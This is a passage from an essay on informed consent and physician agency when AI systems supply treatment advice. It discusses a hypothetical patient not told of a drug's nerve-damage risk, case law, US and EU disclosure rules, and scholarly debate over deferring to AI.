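Yet a physician can pass on information she does not know by handing over a leaflet she has not read. A patient who finds nerve damage listed in the manufacturer's leaflet has learned what the AI's explanation omitted, and a pharmacist might tell her too. Drug treatment gives the patient more opportunity to learn this way than surgery does, because she usually takes the medicine home and can change her mind before the first dose. The UK court mentioned leaflets and drug labels as evidence that patients can understand medical information, but it used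 them to support a stronger duty on doctors and did not suggest that a leaflet could replace the conversation. A doctor does not meet the duty by bombarding a patient with technical details that she cannot reasonably be expected to follow.

A leaflet could therefore make the seamstress's consent informed if she read it in time and understood it. She would still have to work out for herself whether a smaller chance of relapse was worth the risk to her hands. A physician who had not read the leaflet could do little to help her and might wrongly reassure her.

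A physician may also know more than the AI's explanation covers. In Wu and colleagues' randomised study, for example, physicians included appropriate actions that the assistant had left out. The argument is strongest when a physician is prescribing an unfamiliar drug, which is also when they have most reason to ask an AI system.

Long before LLMs, physicians prescribed new drugs after reading an abstract or talking to a colleague, and some of their patients never heard about important side effects. If the argument is sound, many of those patients gave uninformed consent too. That conclusion is uncomfortable but probably true, and it doesn't excuse the same failure when AI causes it. AI may also make the failure more common, because it can supply a dose alone, whereas a physician who looked up the dose in the official prescribing information would come across the list of side effects.

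The objection does show that consent cannot depend on facts nobody has discovered. If this drug also damaged the kidneys after 20 years and no one yet knew, patients today could still give informed consent to it, preferably after hearing that its long-term effects were uncertain. A careful physician could also easily miss a fact that someone has discovered, such as a side effect first reported that morning. A patient who was not told about it would lack a material fact, but it would be unfair to blame her physician.

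By contrast, anyone who opened the trial report would have found the nerve damage in 4 of every 100 patients. In *Montgomery*, the court treated identifying a treatment's risks as a matter of professional expertise, but not deciding whether to discuss them with the patient. This suggests that two standards apply to the seamstress's physician. Other competent physicians set the standard for what a prescriber of this drug ought to know, and the patient's needs determine how much of it she should be told. Both judgments predate LLMs, but a physician who had relied on a colleague's incomplete summary would face the same two questions.

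With these corrections, the argument holds for the seamstress, because she lacked a material fact that her physician could readily have found and that no other source supplied. The physician's honesty affects how harshly anyone should judge them, but the seamstress still lacked that fact.

### Four changes to the seamstress's case

Suppose the AI's explanation had been complete, covering both the nerve damage and the age limit, and the physician had repeated it to the seamstress without checking it. She understands what she is agreeing to, so her consent is informed, and no court could find an undisclosed risk. But the physician was still relying on luck, because they would have repeated an incomplete explanation just as readily. They may also struggle to answer her questions. If she asks whether the numbness starts suddenly or gradually, and the explanation doesn't include this, the physician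 can't continue the conversation that the UK court had in mind. This way of obtaining consent is unsound, and a physician who uses it with hundreds of patients will sooner or later pass on an incomplete explanation.

If the explanation omits the nerve damage but her hands stay healthy, her consent is as defective as before. She decided before anyone could know the outcome, and without a fact that might have changed her mind. At the trial's rates, 96 of every 100 patients in her position would escape the damage, and most of them would never learn that anything had been left out. Each would still have run a risk she had not agreed to run, and consent is meant to protect the patient's entitlement under *Montgomery* to decide whether to run such a risk, as well as to protect her from injury.

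The UK court accepted that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear that she would rather not hear about them. If the seamstress had made that clear, her consent could have been valid without any mention of nerve damage. Asking no questions would not have been enough. The *Canterbury* judges required physicians to volunteer what the patient needs to know, since she may be too confused, frightened, overawed or ashamed to ask.

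A patient who clearly declines to hear about the risks of a treatment excuses her physician from describing them, but not from knowing them. When she says "I'd rather leave that to you," she presumably assumes that the physician knows the risks and has weighed them for her. The seamstress's physician could not have done so, having never heard of the risk to her hands. If she had declined to hear about the risks, nobody would have considered that one at all.

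In the last variation, the physician tells her that 4 in 100 patients suffer nerve damage but describes the benefit only in the AI's words, "cuts relapse by a third". Both statements are true, but she cannot use them to compare the risk with the benefit. In her trial, the drug prevented ten relapses for every four cases of nerve damage. If relapses had instead fallen from 3 to 2 in 100, the same phrase would be just as accurate, but the drug would damage four patients' hands for every relapse it prevented. Many people would accept the drug in the first case but refuse it in the second.

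The seamstress's consent here is better informed than in the original case, but it still falls short, because a patient who can't tell a large benefit from a small one can't decide whether it is worth the risk. How a court would rule is less clear. The physician disclosed the injury and its frequency, which is what most claims are about, so she would have to rely on the broader requirement that patients understand the anticipated benefits. A physician could avoid the problem by giving both figures per 100 patients.

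### Defective consent without a winnable lawsuit

A patient whose consent was defective may still have no legal claim. According to Cohen, an American patient must show that the physician failed to disclose a specific risk as the governing standard required, that the risk materialised, and that disclosure would have led her, or a prudent person in her position, to decide differently. The claim also fails if an exception such as an emergency applies. The *Canterbury* judges said that if the undisclosed risk never materialises, the omission, however unpardonable, is "legally without consequence".

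Most patients don't meet these requirements. Suppose again that 100 people take the seamstress's drug without being told about the risk of nerve damage, and that 25 of them would have refused it had they known. All 100 gave uninformed consent. Four suffer nerve damage. If the 25 are as prone to it as the others, one of the four is among them. Only that patient was both injured and denied a choice that would have prevented the injury. Another 24 would have refused the drug but weren't harmed by it, and three were injured but would have taken it anyway.

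Those three might have a different complaint if nobody told them to stop the drug at the first tingling and doing so would have limited the damage. The *Canterbury* judges described a physician's duty to instruct patients about precautions separately from the duty to disclose risks before a decision. A patient who would have accepted the drug anyway could still have been harmed because nobody gave that instruction.

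Proving what a patient would have decided is difficult because she already knows how the treatment turned out. The *Canterbury* judges feared that hindsight and bitterness would distort her testimony, so they asked what a prudent person in her position would have done. If three-quarters of patients would have accepted the drug, a patient who would truly have refused it could still lose under that test. The seamstress might have a better chance than most if she argued that her position includes her trade.

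In *Montgomery*, the court considered what the patient herself would have chosen. The trial judge had rejected her evidence that she would have had a caesarean, but he had asked how she would have reacted to the very small risk of grave injury to the baby. The Supreme Court asked how she would have reacted to the 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia and its possible consequences. On that question, her strongest evidence was the obstetrician's own testimony that the patient would have requested a caesarean. The way a court describes the undisclosed risk can therefore decide a case. "Peripheral neuropathy in 4% of patients" and "a 1 in 25 chance of never threading a needle again" could describe the same side effect, but a judge might expect a seamstress to react to them differently.

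Whether a patient can sue over a lack of informed consent also depends on where she lives. Some American states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, as Cohen notes, so a patient who received tablets there could not bring such a claim. She might still argue that her physician had been careless in choosing or monitoring the drug, but that claim would concern liability for bad advice. These legal limits don't change what she understood when she agreed, so a low number of successful lawsuits would be very weak evidence of how many patients had given informed consent.

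### When AI also writes the consent form

A hospital could also ask an AI system to write the consent form. This can help if the system rewrites an official list of risks in words that patients understand. It makes matters worse if the system writes the form from its own earlier advice, because the form will tend to repeat any omission in that advice and make the two documents appear to confirm each other.

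The two court judgments suggest what such a form should contain. The *Canterbury* judges wanted a plain account of what the treatment is meant to achieve, the alternatives, and the risks of both treatment and no treatment. The gaps that experts found in chatbots' patient instructions make it doubtful that AI text will cover all of this unaided. Even a complete form can leave a patient confused. To learn whether a form works, researchers would have to ask patients afterwards what the drug could do to them and how likely that was. Readability scores don't measure this understanding, since a patient can easily read "cuts relapse by a third" without learning how likely a relapse is.

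A hospital also could not solve the problem by adding a line to the consent form in which patients accept that AI-written information may be incomplete. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that consent cannot make it acceptable to use an AI tool that the physician has good reason to think is faulty. Patients cannot assess such a tool or make up for its defects, so those who provide care are responsible for its safety. The same reasoning applies to the form. If the seamstress signed it, she would know no more about the risks to her hands than before, and the physician would still be the one with the training to find out.

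## Whether patients must be told that AI was used

The seamstress did not know about the risk to her hands or that an AI system had recommended the drug. Disclosing AI use means telling a patient that an AI system contributed to the advice, which is separate from telling her the treatment's risks. A physician could mention the AI without mentioning the nerve damage, or the reverse.

A physician could tell a patient that they used an AI system, that they adopted its recommendation unchanged, or that nobody checked the recommendation. Lawyers and ethicists have mostly argued about whether patients should be told that AI was used, but a patient would learn much more from hearing that nobody checked its recommendation.

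### What a patient would learn

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI answers leave out a material risk in 10 of every 100 cases, and that physicians who check find it in 8 of those 10. Their patients would not hear about a material risk in 2 of 100 cases, compared with 10 of 100 for patients whose physicians don't check. If half of physicians check, a patient who knows only that her physician used AI has a 6 in 100 chance of not hearing about one. Suppose physicians working without AI also leave out a material risk in 6 of 100 cases. Then learning that her physician used AI should not change the patient's estimate, but learning that nobody checked the AI's answer should raise it to 10 in 100.

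Nobody knows the real error rates. A patient may also care about AI for reasons unrelated to error. She may object to a company handling her records, or want a person to decide what goes into her body. But if her concern is safety, she learns little from being told only that AI was used.

Telling a patient how much the AI shaped the advice would inform her more than telling her only that AI was used. If her physician chose the drug independently and the AI then agreed, she has something close to two opinions. If the physician simply adopted the AI's answer, she has only one, though she probably believes that her physician weighed the drug's benefits and harms for her.

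The fact that nobody checked the AI's advice is the most clearly material of the three, but physicians are unlikely ever to disclose it. A physician who realises that they haven't looked up the drug can usually do so in a few minutes, and otherwise they won't know that there is anything to disclose. A duty to disclose unchecked advice would therefore work mainly by prompting physicians to check it.

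### The comparison with substitute surgeons

Cohen imagines a physician who recommends surgery for prostate cancer and explains its risks at length, but doesn't mention that an AI system chose surgery over monitoring. He concludes that under American case law, leaving this out would usually not breach the duty to obtain informed consent. Physicians draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and no court expects them to list these influences, so they need not list AI either if it is one more influence.

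Cases about substitute surgeons, however, support disclosure. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient asked for Dr Pirozzi to remove his kidney stones, but two colleagues operated while Pirozzi was off duty. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a patient has the right to know who will operate. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Oklahoma Supreme Court required a physician to get the patient's consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation, thereby raising the risk of injury. A patient whose physician lets an AI system choose the treatment might similarly have agreed to one decision-maker and got another. Cohen finds this comparison strongest when the physician adopts the AI's recommendation automatically, as the seamstress's physician did.

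The comparison has limits, since patients probably expect a particular person to operate on them more than they expect that person to do all the thinking. Cohen tests it by imagining a urologist who makes diagnostic recommendations about breast cancer without the patient's knowledge. Most people would object, but perhaps only because they expect a urologist to get it wrong, which would be malpractice rather than a failure of consent. Cohen is not sure that the objection would disappear if the urologist's work met the proper standard.

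A physician who can prescribe an unfamiliar drug only with an AI system's help resembles an inexperienced surgeon. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a patient became quadriplegic after aneurysm surgery, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a reasonable patient would have wanted to know how little experience her surgeon had. Most American courts, however, have refused to make physicians disclose their experience, because they treat only information about the procedure itself as material.

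A patient may have a stronger legal claim if she asks whether AI was used. Cohen thinks that a physician who falsely denied using it could face a claim for breach of informed consent. This is uncertain, because at least one court rejected such a claim from a patient who was misled when she asked about her surgeon's qualifications. The court suggested that she might sue for fraud instead. Few patients will think to ask about AI unless somebody has mentioned it.

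Cohen also considers whether patients should be told about AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. He thinks AI is more like aspirin than like a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A patient would surely want to know if her physician had picked a drug with the toy, but physicians recommend aspirin without telling patients that they themselves don't know how it works. They need only a good reason to believe that it works, which a regulator's approval can provide. A general LLM usually has no such approval for choosing treatments. Even when a system has been well tested, the tests show only how reliable its answers are on average, and the seamstress's physician needed to know whether this particular answer was complete.

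*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from similar cases. Courts already care who makes a medical judgement when a surgeon sends a substitute, a trainee takes part or a hospital outsources the reading of a scan. Rodriguez therefore argues that a nonhuman judgement is a material fact under the reasonable-patient test from *Canterbury*, and proposes that physicians tell patients about AI once it is more than a background tool and plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Physicians would not have to explain how the AI works, and patients would not gain a veto over its use.

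The disagreement is partly about what consent protects. A physician who describes the drug fully has done enough if consent protects patients only from unknown risks. But if it also protects a patient's choice of whose judgement to trust, she can lose that choice when she isn't told about the AI, even if its advice is perfect. The surgical cases support this broader view, but courts have applied it mostly to people who operate on patients, so it may not cover the seamstress, who was given tablets.

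Rodriguez's rule would probably cover her, because both the choice of drug and the reasons for it came from the AI. It would be harder to apply to a physician who already favoured a drug and became more confident after reading the AI's answer, because that physician may not know how much the AI contributed. Patients would also get the same notice whether their physician had spent an hour checking the answer or had not checked it at all.

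### Judging by harm and by who decides

Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, would decide what to tell patients about each AI tool based on how much physical harm it could cause and whether patients could act on the information. A patient can do little with the knowledge that software moved her scan up a radiologist's reading list. If told about the AI, however, the seamstress could have asked what else the drug does, read the leaflet before her first dose, or sought a second opinion. The possible harm to her was also lasting, so both criteria strongly support disclosure in her case.

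According to Stanford Health Policy's 2025 summary of their article, Mello and colleagues focus on tools with human oversight because autonomous AI is rare in health care. This reasonably describes how hospitals set up these tools, but a physician who signs whatever the system recommends provides no real oversight. Anyone applying the framework therefore has to estimate the risk of harm from what the physician actually does.

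In *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues write mainly about Swiss law but think their conclusions broadly apply elsewhere in Europe. They see no general duty to tell patients about AI that only advises, since doctors use plenty of other software without asking permission. They make exceptions when AI makes the decision and when patient data leave the hospital. They also argue that doctors should discuss the AI's role if it recommends a significantly riskier treatment and the doctors disagree with it.

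In their view, a program that checks for drug interactions needs no explicit consent. An AI system that predicts future atrial fibrillation from a normal electrocardiogram does need it, because the physician has never seen the abnormal rhythm and cannot verify the prediction. A patient who accepts the prediction may take anti-clotting drugs for life.

The seamstress's physician could have checked the AI's advice but didn't. With the electrocardiogram, the physician may be able to do no more than disclose that AI was used. The patient is in much the same position in both cases, because she is deciding on the basis of AI output that no person has confirmed.

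The exception for data may matter more in practice than the one for decisions. A physician who pastes a patient's history into a public chatbot sends it to an outside company. Depending on local law, the patient may have a right to know this and to refuse, even if the physician checks the whole answer. Such a notice would protect the patient's privacy, but she would not learn from it how good the advice is.

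### The case against a duty to disclose

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that clinicians have no duty to tell patients they used AI, and answers four arguments for such a duty. The article covers systems that advise clinicians and do not keep learning after release. Hatherley addresses only whether staying silent is wrong, so mentioning AI might still be wise.

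One argument for telling patients is that AI is risky, because it can fail in a new hospital, treat some ethnic groups worse than others, or be tampered with. Hatherley replies that the danger from tampering is exaggerated and that doctors don't warn patients about their own biases either. He adds that if a system is unreliable, the clinic should limit its role or stop using it.

Another argument for telling patients is that they have a right to refuse AI. The ethicists Ploug and Holm base this right on patients' reasonable worries about how the technology may affect society. Hatherley objects that people also have reasonable worries about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting treatment, but nobody thinks this gives each patient a right to opt out. A right to refuse AI would also require hospitals to keep a second set of X-ray machines without AI once ordinary ones contain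 it.

The argument from materiality is that many patients would change their decision if they knew about the AI. Hatherley answers that patients' preferences alone cannot determine what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but that would not oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. He adds that it is irrational to distrust an algorithm that outperforms people, so a "reasonable" patient would not.

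This answer works for a general dislike of AI but not for concern about unchecked advice. A doctor's sexuality has no bearing on whether the treatment is right, whereas checking the AI's advice can reveal a side effect it left out. A reasonable patient could trust AI more than they trust most doctors and still want someone to look up the drug.

The last argument is that AI threatens patients' autonomy by importing values that the patients don't share. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, favoured treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to improve it. Hatherley points out that textbooks contain values too, and that the threat is negligible as long as the clinician knows what the system favours and discusses the options with the patient. The seamstress's physician did neither. Hatherley would probably agree that this was wrong, but would blame the physician for giving the AI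 too large a role, not for failing to mention it.

His strongest objection is that disclosure can burden patients with risks that someone else should have removed. A clinic that tells every patient about its AI can claim to have done its duty, and its managers, doctors and suppliers can use the notice to deflect blame when something goes wrong. The patient, the person least able to judge the system, then appears to have accepted its faults. Spector-Bagdady and London's argument that consent cannot excuse a faulty tool supports the same conclusion.

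Defenders of disclosure can reply that patients cannot question the use of AI if they do not know about it. The seamstress trusted her physician's account partly because she thought it came from the physician's own knowledge. If she had known it came from an AI, she might have asked whether anyone had looked up the side effects, which could have exposed the omission.

Both points are sound, and they conflict only if disclosure excuses the clinic from checking the advice. A surgeon who tells a patient that nobody has sterilised the instruments has told her something material, but he still has to sterilise them. Likewise, a physician who admits to not having checked the AI's advice should check it. Disclosure is a useful backup when the physician fails to do so, but it is unreliable, because a frightened patient of 78 may hear "I used an AI system" and ask nothing.

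### Advisory tools that physicians always follow

If a physician adopts every recommendation from an advisory tool, the tool in practice determines what treatment patients receive, even though its software is unchanged and a person signs each order. The table applies the five positions to that physician and to one who weighs the AI's advice against other evidence.

| Position | Physician weighs the AI's advice | Physician adopts it every time |
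|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Probably no legal duty to disclose | A claim is more plausible but could still fail |
| Mello and colleagues | Depends on possible harm and what the patient could do | Same test, with a greater risk of harm |
| Shaw and colleagues | No duty, though doctors may mention it | Consent needed if AI has largely replaced the doctor's decision |
| Rodriguez | Duty if AI took a meaningful part | Duty to acknowledge it |
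| Hatherley | No duty | No duty to disclose, but the physician is misusing the tool |

Shaw and colleagues' position is the hardest to apply to the physician who always agrees. They say that consent may be unnecessary if doctors can interpret the AI's results and make their own recommendation. The seamstress's physician could have done that, so on a literal reading her consent to the AI was unnecessary. But they require consent to automated decisions because patients don't expect AI to replace their doctor's judgement. The seamstress didn't expect it either, so that reason applies to her whether her physician couldn't judge the advice or just didn't.

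Such a physician is also hard to identify from records. Suppose a system is right in 97 of 100 cases. A physician who catches every error will follow it 97 times, and one who never checks will follow it 100 times. Over only 20 cases, the two could easily have identical records. An auditor would learn more from the cases where the AI was wrong, but a patient has no way to examine those.

### What patients say they want

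Mello and colleagues report that 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about the use of AI in their care. In other recent surveys they cite, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. Between 70% and 80% had low expectations that it would improve important aspects of their care.

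These figures are good evidence that people want a notice, but weaker evidence that the information is material. People can want to know something that would not affect their decision, and survey respondents give up nothing by saying yes to more information. "Relying on AI" could also mean anything from getting a second opinion to following the AI automatically. Cohen suggests a better test, in which researchers show people the same medical recommendation with and without a mention of AI and see whether they accept it. He guesses that patients would care most when the decision is important and the physician follows the AI automatically.

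*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports experiments in which more than 2,000 people read medical advice attributed to a physician, an AI system or a physician using AI. Participants rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, even when a physician was also involved, and were less willing to follow it. This weakens one of Hatherley's replies, that nobody had shown that distrust of algorithms extends to the people who use them. But the participants were judging imagined consultations, and a patient who has known her doctor for ten years may react differently.

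The loss of trust could harm patients if it leads them to reject good advice. Suppose 100 patients refuse the seamstress's drug only because they heard the word "AI". At the trial's rates, ten more would relapse within two years, and four fewer would have nerve damage. Any who would welcome that trade-off still would not have chosen it, because they refused for a reason unrelated to the drug. Physicians could reduce this risk by also saying, truthfully, what they had checked.

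Today's surveys are a poor basis for a permanent rule because patients' attitudes may change as AI becomes familiar. Cohen notes that whether patients care about AI depends partly on how common they think it is, which depends on whether doctors tell them. A special notice might also suggest to patients that AI is more dangerous than the other things that influence a doctor.

### What the law requires

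Texas has one of the broadest American disclosure laws. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, requires health-care practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients. These purposes include treatment recommendations based on the patient's medical record. The law allows civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each knowing one.

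A Texas physician who gave an AI system the seamstress's record would have to tell her that they had used AI. The statute does not require the physician to say how much the AI shaped the advice or whether anyone checked it. The Texas Medical Association points out in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* that the statute also doesn't specify how to make the disclosure. A physician who asked only a general question about the drug, without using her record, might not have to disclose anything.

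A second statute, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, took effect in January 2026. When providers use AI "in relation to health care service or treatment", they must give the patient a notice by the date the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be clear and in plain language, but providers can give it through a link to a web page. Patients cannot sue under the Act, and the attorney general must give a provider 60 days to correct a violation before going to court.

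The wording leaves some doubt about whether the duty covers physicians who consult AI privately. The notice must tell people that they are "interacting with an artificial intelligence system", and the seamstress interacted only with her physician. The American Medical Association reads the duty more broadly, as covering any AI system used in a health-care service or treatment.

*California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws) is narrower. It covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic produces with generative AI. Each message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The law does not apply to an AI recommendation that a physician reads and then explains in their own words. It also exempts any message that a licensed provider has "read and reviewed".

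That exemption makes sense if review catches errors, but in Biro's simulation physicians let many faulty drafts through unedited. If a physician in California did the same with a letter that omitted the nerve damage, the patient might see no disclaimer because the physician had reviewed the letter. Yet a careless review could leave her no safer than if nobody had read it.

Few other American laws deal with treatment advice outside mental health care. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counted 33 health AI bills signed into law in 22 states by the middle of the year, and most of those on clinical care concerned therapy. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes an Arizona regulation that requires more than notice. From January 2027, behavioural health professionals there must obtain and document informed consent before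 providing services that involve AI. Rhode Island now requires providers to tell patients when AI documents a visit (Rhode Island Legislature, *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use*, 2026), but that law alone would not require them to tell a patient that AI had chosen her drug.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include explicit consent. An organisation that makes such automated decisions must tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Treatment advice usually falls outside these rules because a physician makes the final decision.

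A treatment decision may still count as automated under EU data-protection law if the physician always follows the AI. European data-protection authorities have said in guidance that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning could cover an AI recommendation that a physician adopts without checking it, but a court would still have to decide whether it extends to medicine.

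## Who makes the decision: the agency of clinician and patient

Whether a physician's involvement was more than a token gesture also matters outside data-protection law. A signature shows that a physician authorised a treatment, but not that she decided on it. To decide, she must judge the treatment for reasons she herself holds, be able to reject the AI's advice, and be able to answer for the result. Patients exercise agency by choosing according to their own values, asking about the treatment, and refusing it if they wish.

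The clinician's agency can fail without the patient's failing, and vice versa. Suppose the AI's explanation had included the nerve damage and the age limit, and the seamstress's physician had read it out to her. The physician would have exercised no judgment, but the seamstress could still have weighed the risk to her hands against the risk of a relapse and refused the drug. Now suppose the physician had studied the trial report, concluded that she should take the drug, and kept quiet about the nerve damage to avoid putting her off. The obstetrician in *Montgomery* reasoned similarly. That physician would have made a real decision and could have defended it, but the seamstress could not have applied her own values to a risk she had never heard of. In the original case, both the physician's and the seamstress's agency failed because neither of them knew about the nerve damage.

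### Three physicians who follow the advice

A physician might sign an AI recommendation without reading it, when she would have prescribed the same drug anyway. Her judgement then plays no part in the decision, since she would have signed a recommendation for another drug just as readily. If the patient asks why she chose this one, she can give sound reasons, but they will not be why she prescribed it. An LLM's explanation of its own answer can likewise be plausible without describing how it reached that answer. The physician still has the agency to judge the recommendation and refuse it, but she does not use it.

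This verdict would change if the clinician had already settled on the drug and read just enough of the AI's advice to see that it recommended the same one. Her own reasons would then have produced the decision, and she would have noticed if the AI had recommended a different drug.

Another physician has 90 seconds for each patient, or 40 patients an hour. Her hospital lets her overrule the AI whenever she likes. If looking up a drug's side effects takes five minutes, doing so for all 40 patients would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. She can object when the advice contradicts something she already knows, but she has no reason to object when it omits a side effect she has never heard of.

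Being able to reject advice therefore requires time and access to other evidence as well as permission, and this physician's employer controls her time. She still has a little agency, because she can check the advice for the two or three patients whom a mistake would hurt most, or tell the hospital that the schedule is unsafe. But she differs from the physician who signed without reading, who could have checked the advice and chose not to.

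The third physician uses an AI system that everyone knows is more accurate than any physician at predicting which drug will prevent a relapse. She has studied its record and follows its advice every time because of its accuracy. This can be her own decision, as it is when she accepts a pathologist's reading of a biopsy. But she has difficulty answering for it, because she can explain why she trusts the system but perhaps not why it picked this drug for this patient. Her reason for trusting it is also weaker when the patient differs from the people in the record. For example, she could learn little about a woman of 78 from a record built on people under 75.

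### The argument for following the more reliable source

Some philosophers would say that the third physician is doing what she ought to do. They treat the AI as an epistemic authority, a source whose word on a subject others have good reason to accept. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, take a strong definition of the term from the philosopher Keren. On this definition, an authority's statement both adds to the listener's evidence and gives her a reason to disregard other evidence she has.

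The argument runs as follows:

1. A physician wants the answer that is most likely to be right.
2. The AI system is right more often than she is.
3. When they disagree, she cannot tell which of them is wrong.
4. She will therefore be right most often if she always follows the system.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the system answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the physician answers 85. Both are right on 82 questions, only the system on 13, only the physician on 3, and neither on 2, so they disagree on 16. If she always follows the system, she gets 95 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she can expect to get 90. She beats the system only if she is right more than half the times she rejects its answer. This is hard, since clinicians in the ear-disease study who rejected the AI's diagnosis were right in only 33 of 104 cases.

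Pozzi and colleagues report that Bjerring and Busch think a physician who meets her duty to seek the truth will adopt the verdict of a superior AI system, although they worry that this violates patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens, more cautiously, think that deferring would seem reasonable when physician and system are similarly confident, because the system has probably learned from several experts. But they think it is hard to know how much weight to give the system's answer without knowing how the system reached it.

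Pozzi and colleagues reject deference as a general rule, partly because the physician and the AI system often have different evidence. In their hypothetical case, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding and chronic kidney disease. An AI system recommends a full dose of anti-clotting drugs. Dr Parker, who can see that the patient is stable and has heard about bad experiences with such drugs, prefers to monitor the clot without treating it. Under Keren's definition, deferring to the system would mean disregarding what she had seen and heard, which was evidence the system didn't have.

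This is a good reply to the claim that she cannot tell who is wrong, because she may be able to tell from the patient in front of her. It helps much less when a physician is prescribing an unfamiliar drug and has no information that the system lacks. Pozzi and colleagues also suggest that Dr Parker might settle on a shorter course of treatment. But a compromise between two treatments can be worse than either, so she would need evidence for the shorter course as well. Their complaint that researchers overstate AI's accuracy may be right about many systems, but it cannot answer an argument whose premise is that the system really is better.

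Kempt and Nagel propose that a physician who disagrees with an AI diagnosis should consult another physician. Extended to treatment, this rule would not have helped the seamstress, because her physician agreed with the AI. Pozzi and colleagues rightly object to treating agreement as safe, since the physician and the AI can both be wrong.

### What accuracy cannot settle

In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) raised an objection to AI treatment advice that applies even when the system makes no factual errors. Watson for Oncology sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups. It put length of life first for every patient, and nobody was told that this was a choice. Patients could still say what they wanted, but only after someone else's priorities had set the order of the list. McDougall argues that the patient's own values should drive the ranking from the start, and calls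 for "value-flexible" systems that allow this.

Hatherley's reply about Watson works only if the clinician knows what the system prioritises and discusses the options with the patient. If the clinician adopts the top-ranked treatment without doing so, the system's priorities determine the choice before the patient has any say.

McDougall's remedy is easier to try with an LLM than it was with Watson, because a physician can type that the patient sews for a living and would rather risk a relapse than lose the feeling in her fingers. But someone has to ask the patient first, and she can give a useful answer only if she knows that the treatment could harm her hands.

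In the Los Angeles Times, physicians James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel describe a case in which an AI symptom checker flagged a retired teacher's abnormal heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. The teacher arrived frightened and convinced that the procedure was the only correct option, but mostly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring, which were also well supported by evidence, suited those aims better. Weinstein, who also works for Microsoft, and Gurel conclude that the AI's advice wasn't wrong but didn't account for what mattered to the patient. This is a single anecdote told to make a point, but it shows how accurate advice can lead to the wrong choice.

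The same is true of the seamstress. At the trial's rates, the drug is worth taking only if she considers nerve damage less than 2.5 times as bad as a relapse. However accurate the AI's estimates of those rates are, they cannot show how bad she considers each harm.

Physicians would still have to ask for consent even if, as a defender of deference to AI might argue, an AI could one day predict patients' preferences, perhaps better than a frightened patient could state them. Consent is an authorisation, so correctly predicting that a patient would agree does not amount to consent.

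Someone must also be able to answer for the choice. Pozzi and colleagues connect this with being able to reconstruct the reasons behind a treatment for the patient. A physician who defers to the AI can say that the system is usually right, which is a decent answer if the patient asks whether the drug prevents relapses, but a poor one if she asks why she should risk her hands. The AI can generate reasons on request, but it cannot lose a licence or pay compensation if those reasons turn out to be bad.

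The case for deference is therefore narrower than its defenders think. A physician with no further evidence should usually accept a better source's estimate of how likely an outcome is, if that source's record covers patients like hers. The seamstress's physician cannot rely on this argument, because the AI had given no estimate of the risk of nerve damage and nobody had asked the seamstress how much her hands mattered to her.

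### What physicians say about their autonomy

Physicians mostly say they remain in charge. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee GPs in Germany between March and June 2026. Fourteen said clinical decisions stay with the physician, and 11 said responsibility does. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Twelve said they dealt with contradictions by comparing the AI's answer with guidelines or other standard sources, and six by questioning the AI again.

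The same trainees were less confident when they talked about AI's influence. Three acknowledged that AI had strongly swayed them or come close to it. Seven thought GPs were especially easy to influence because they cover so many subjects and often have no colleague at hand. Seven feared that doctors using AI might feel less responsible. Nine used AI to confirm a view they had already formed. This should help them notice when the AI suggests a wrong drug, but it gives them little protection when they and the AI have both missed the same thing.

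*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2024 with seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics. All seven thought that AI should not replace physicians as decision-makers, and most expected no loss of autonomy. Some, however, expected cost pressure. One imagined health insurers urging physicians to listen to the AI, which would make its advice harder to reject even when a physician clearly saw its faults.

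The experiments are less reassuring than the interviews. Physicians in Biro's simulation sent more than a third of the faulty drafts without editing them, and physicians treating the invented Lyndsay syndrome followed meaningless labels regardless of their general views on AI. The interviews and experiments don't strictly contradict each other, because different physicians took part and nobody observed the German trainees at work. A physician can also accurately report that nobody overrules her, even though the advice changes what she thinks is right. Dreher and colleagues add that some trainees may have given the answers they thought respectable.

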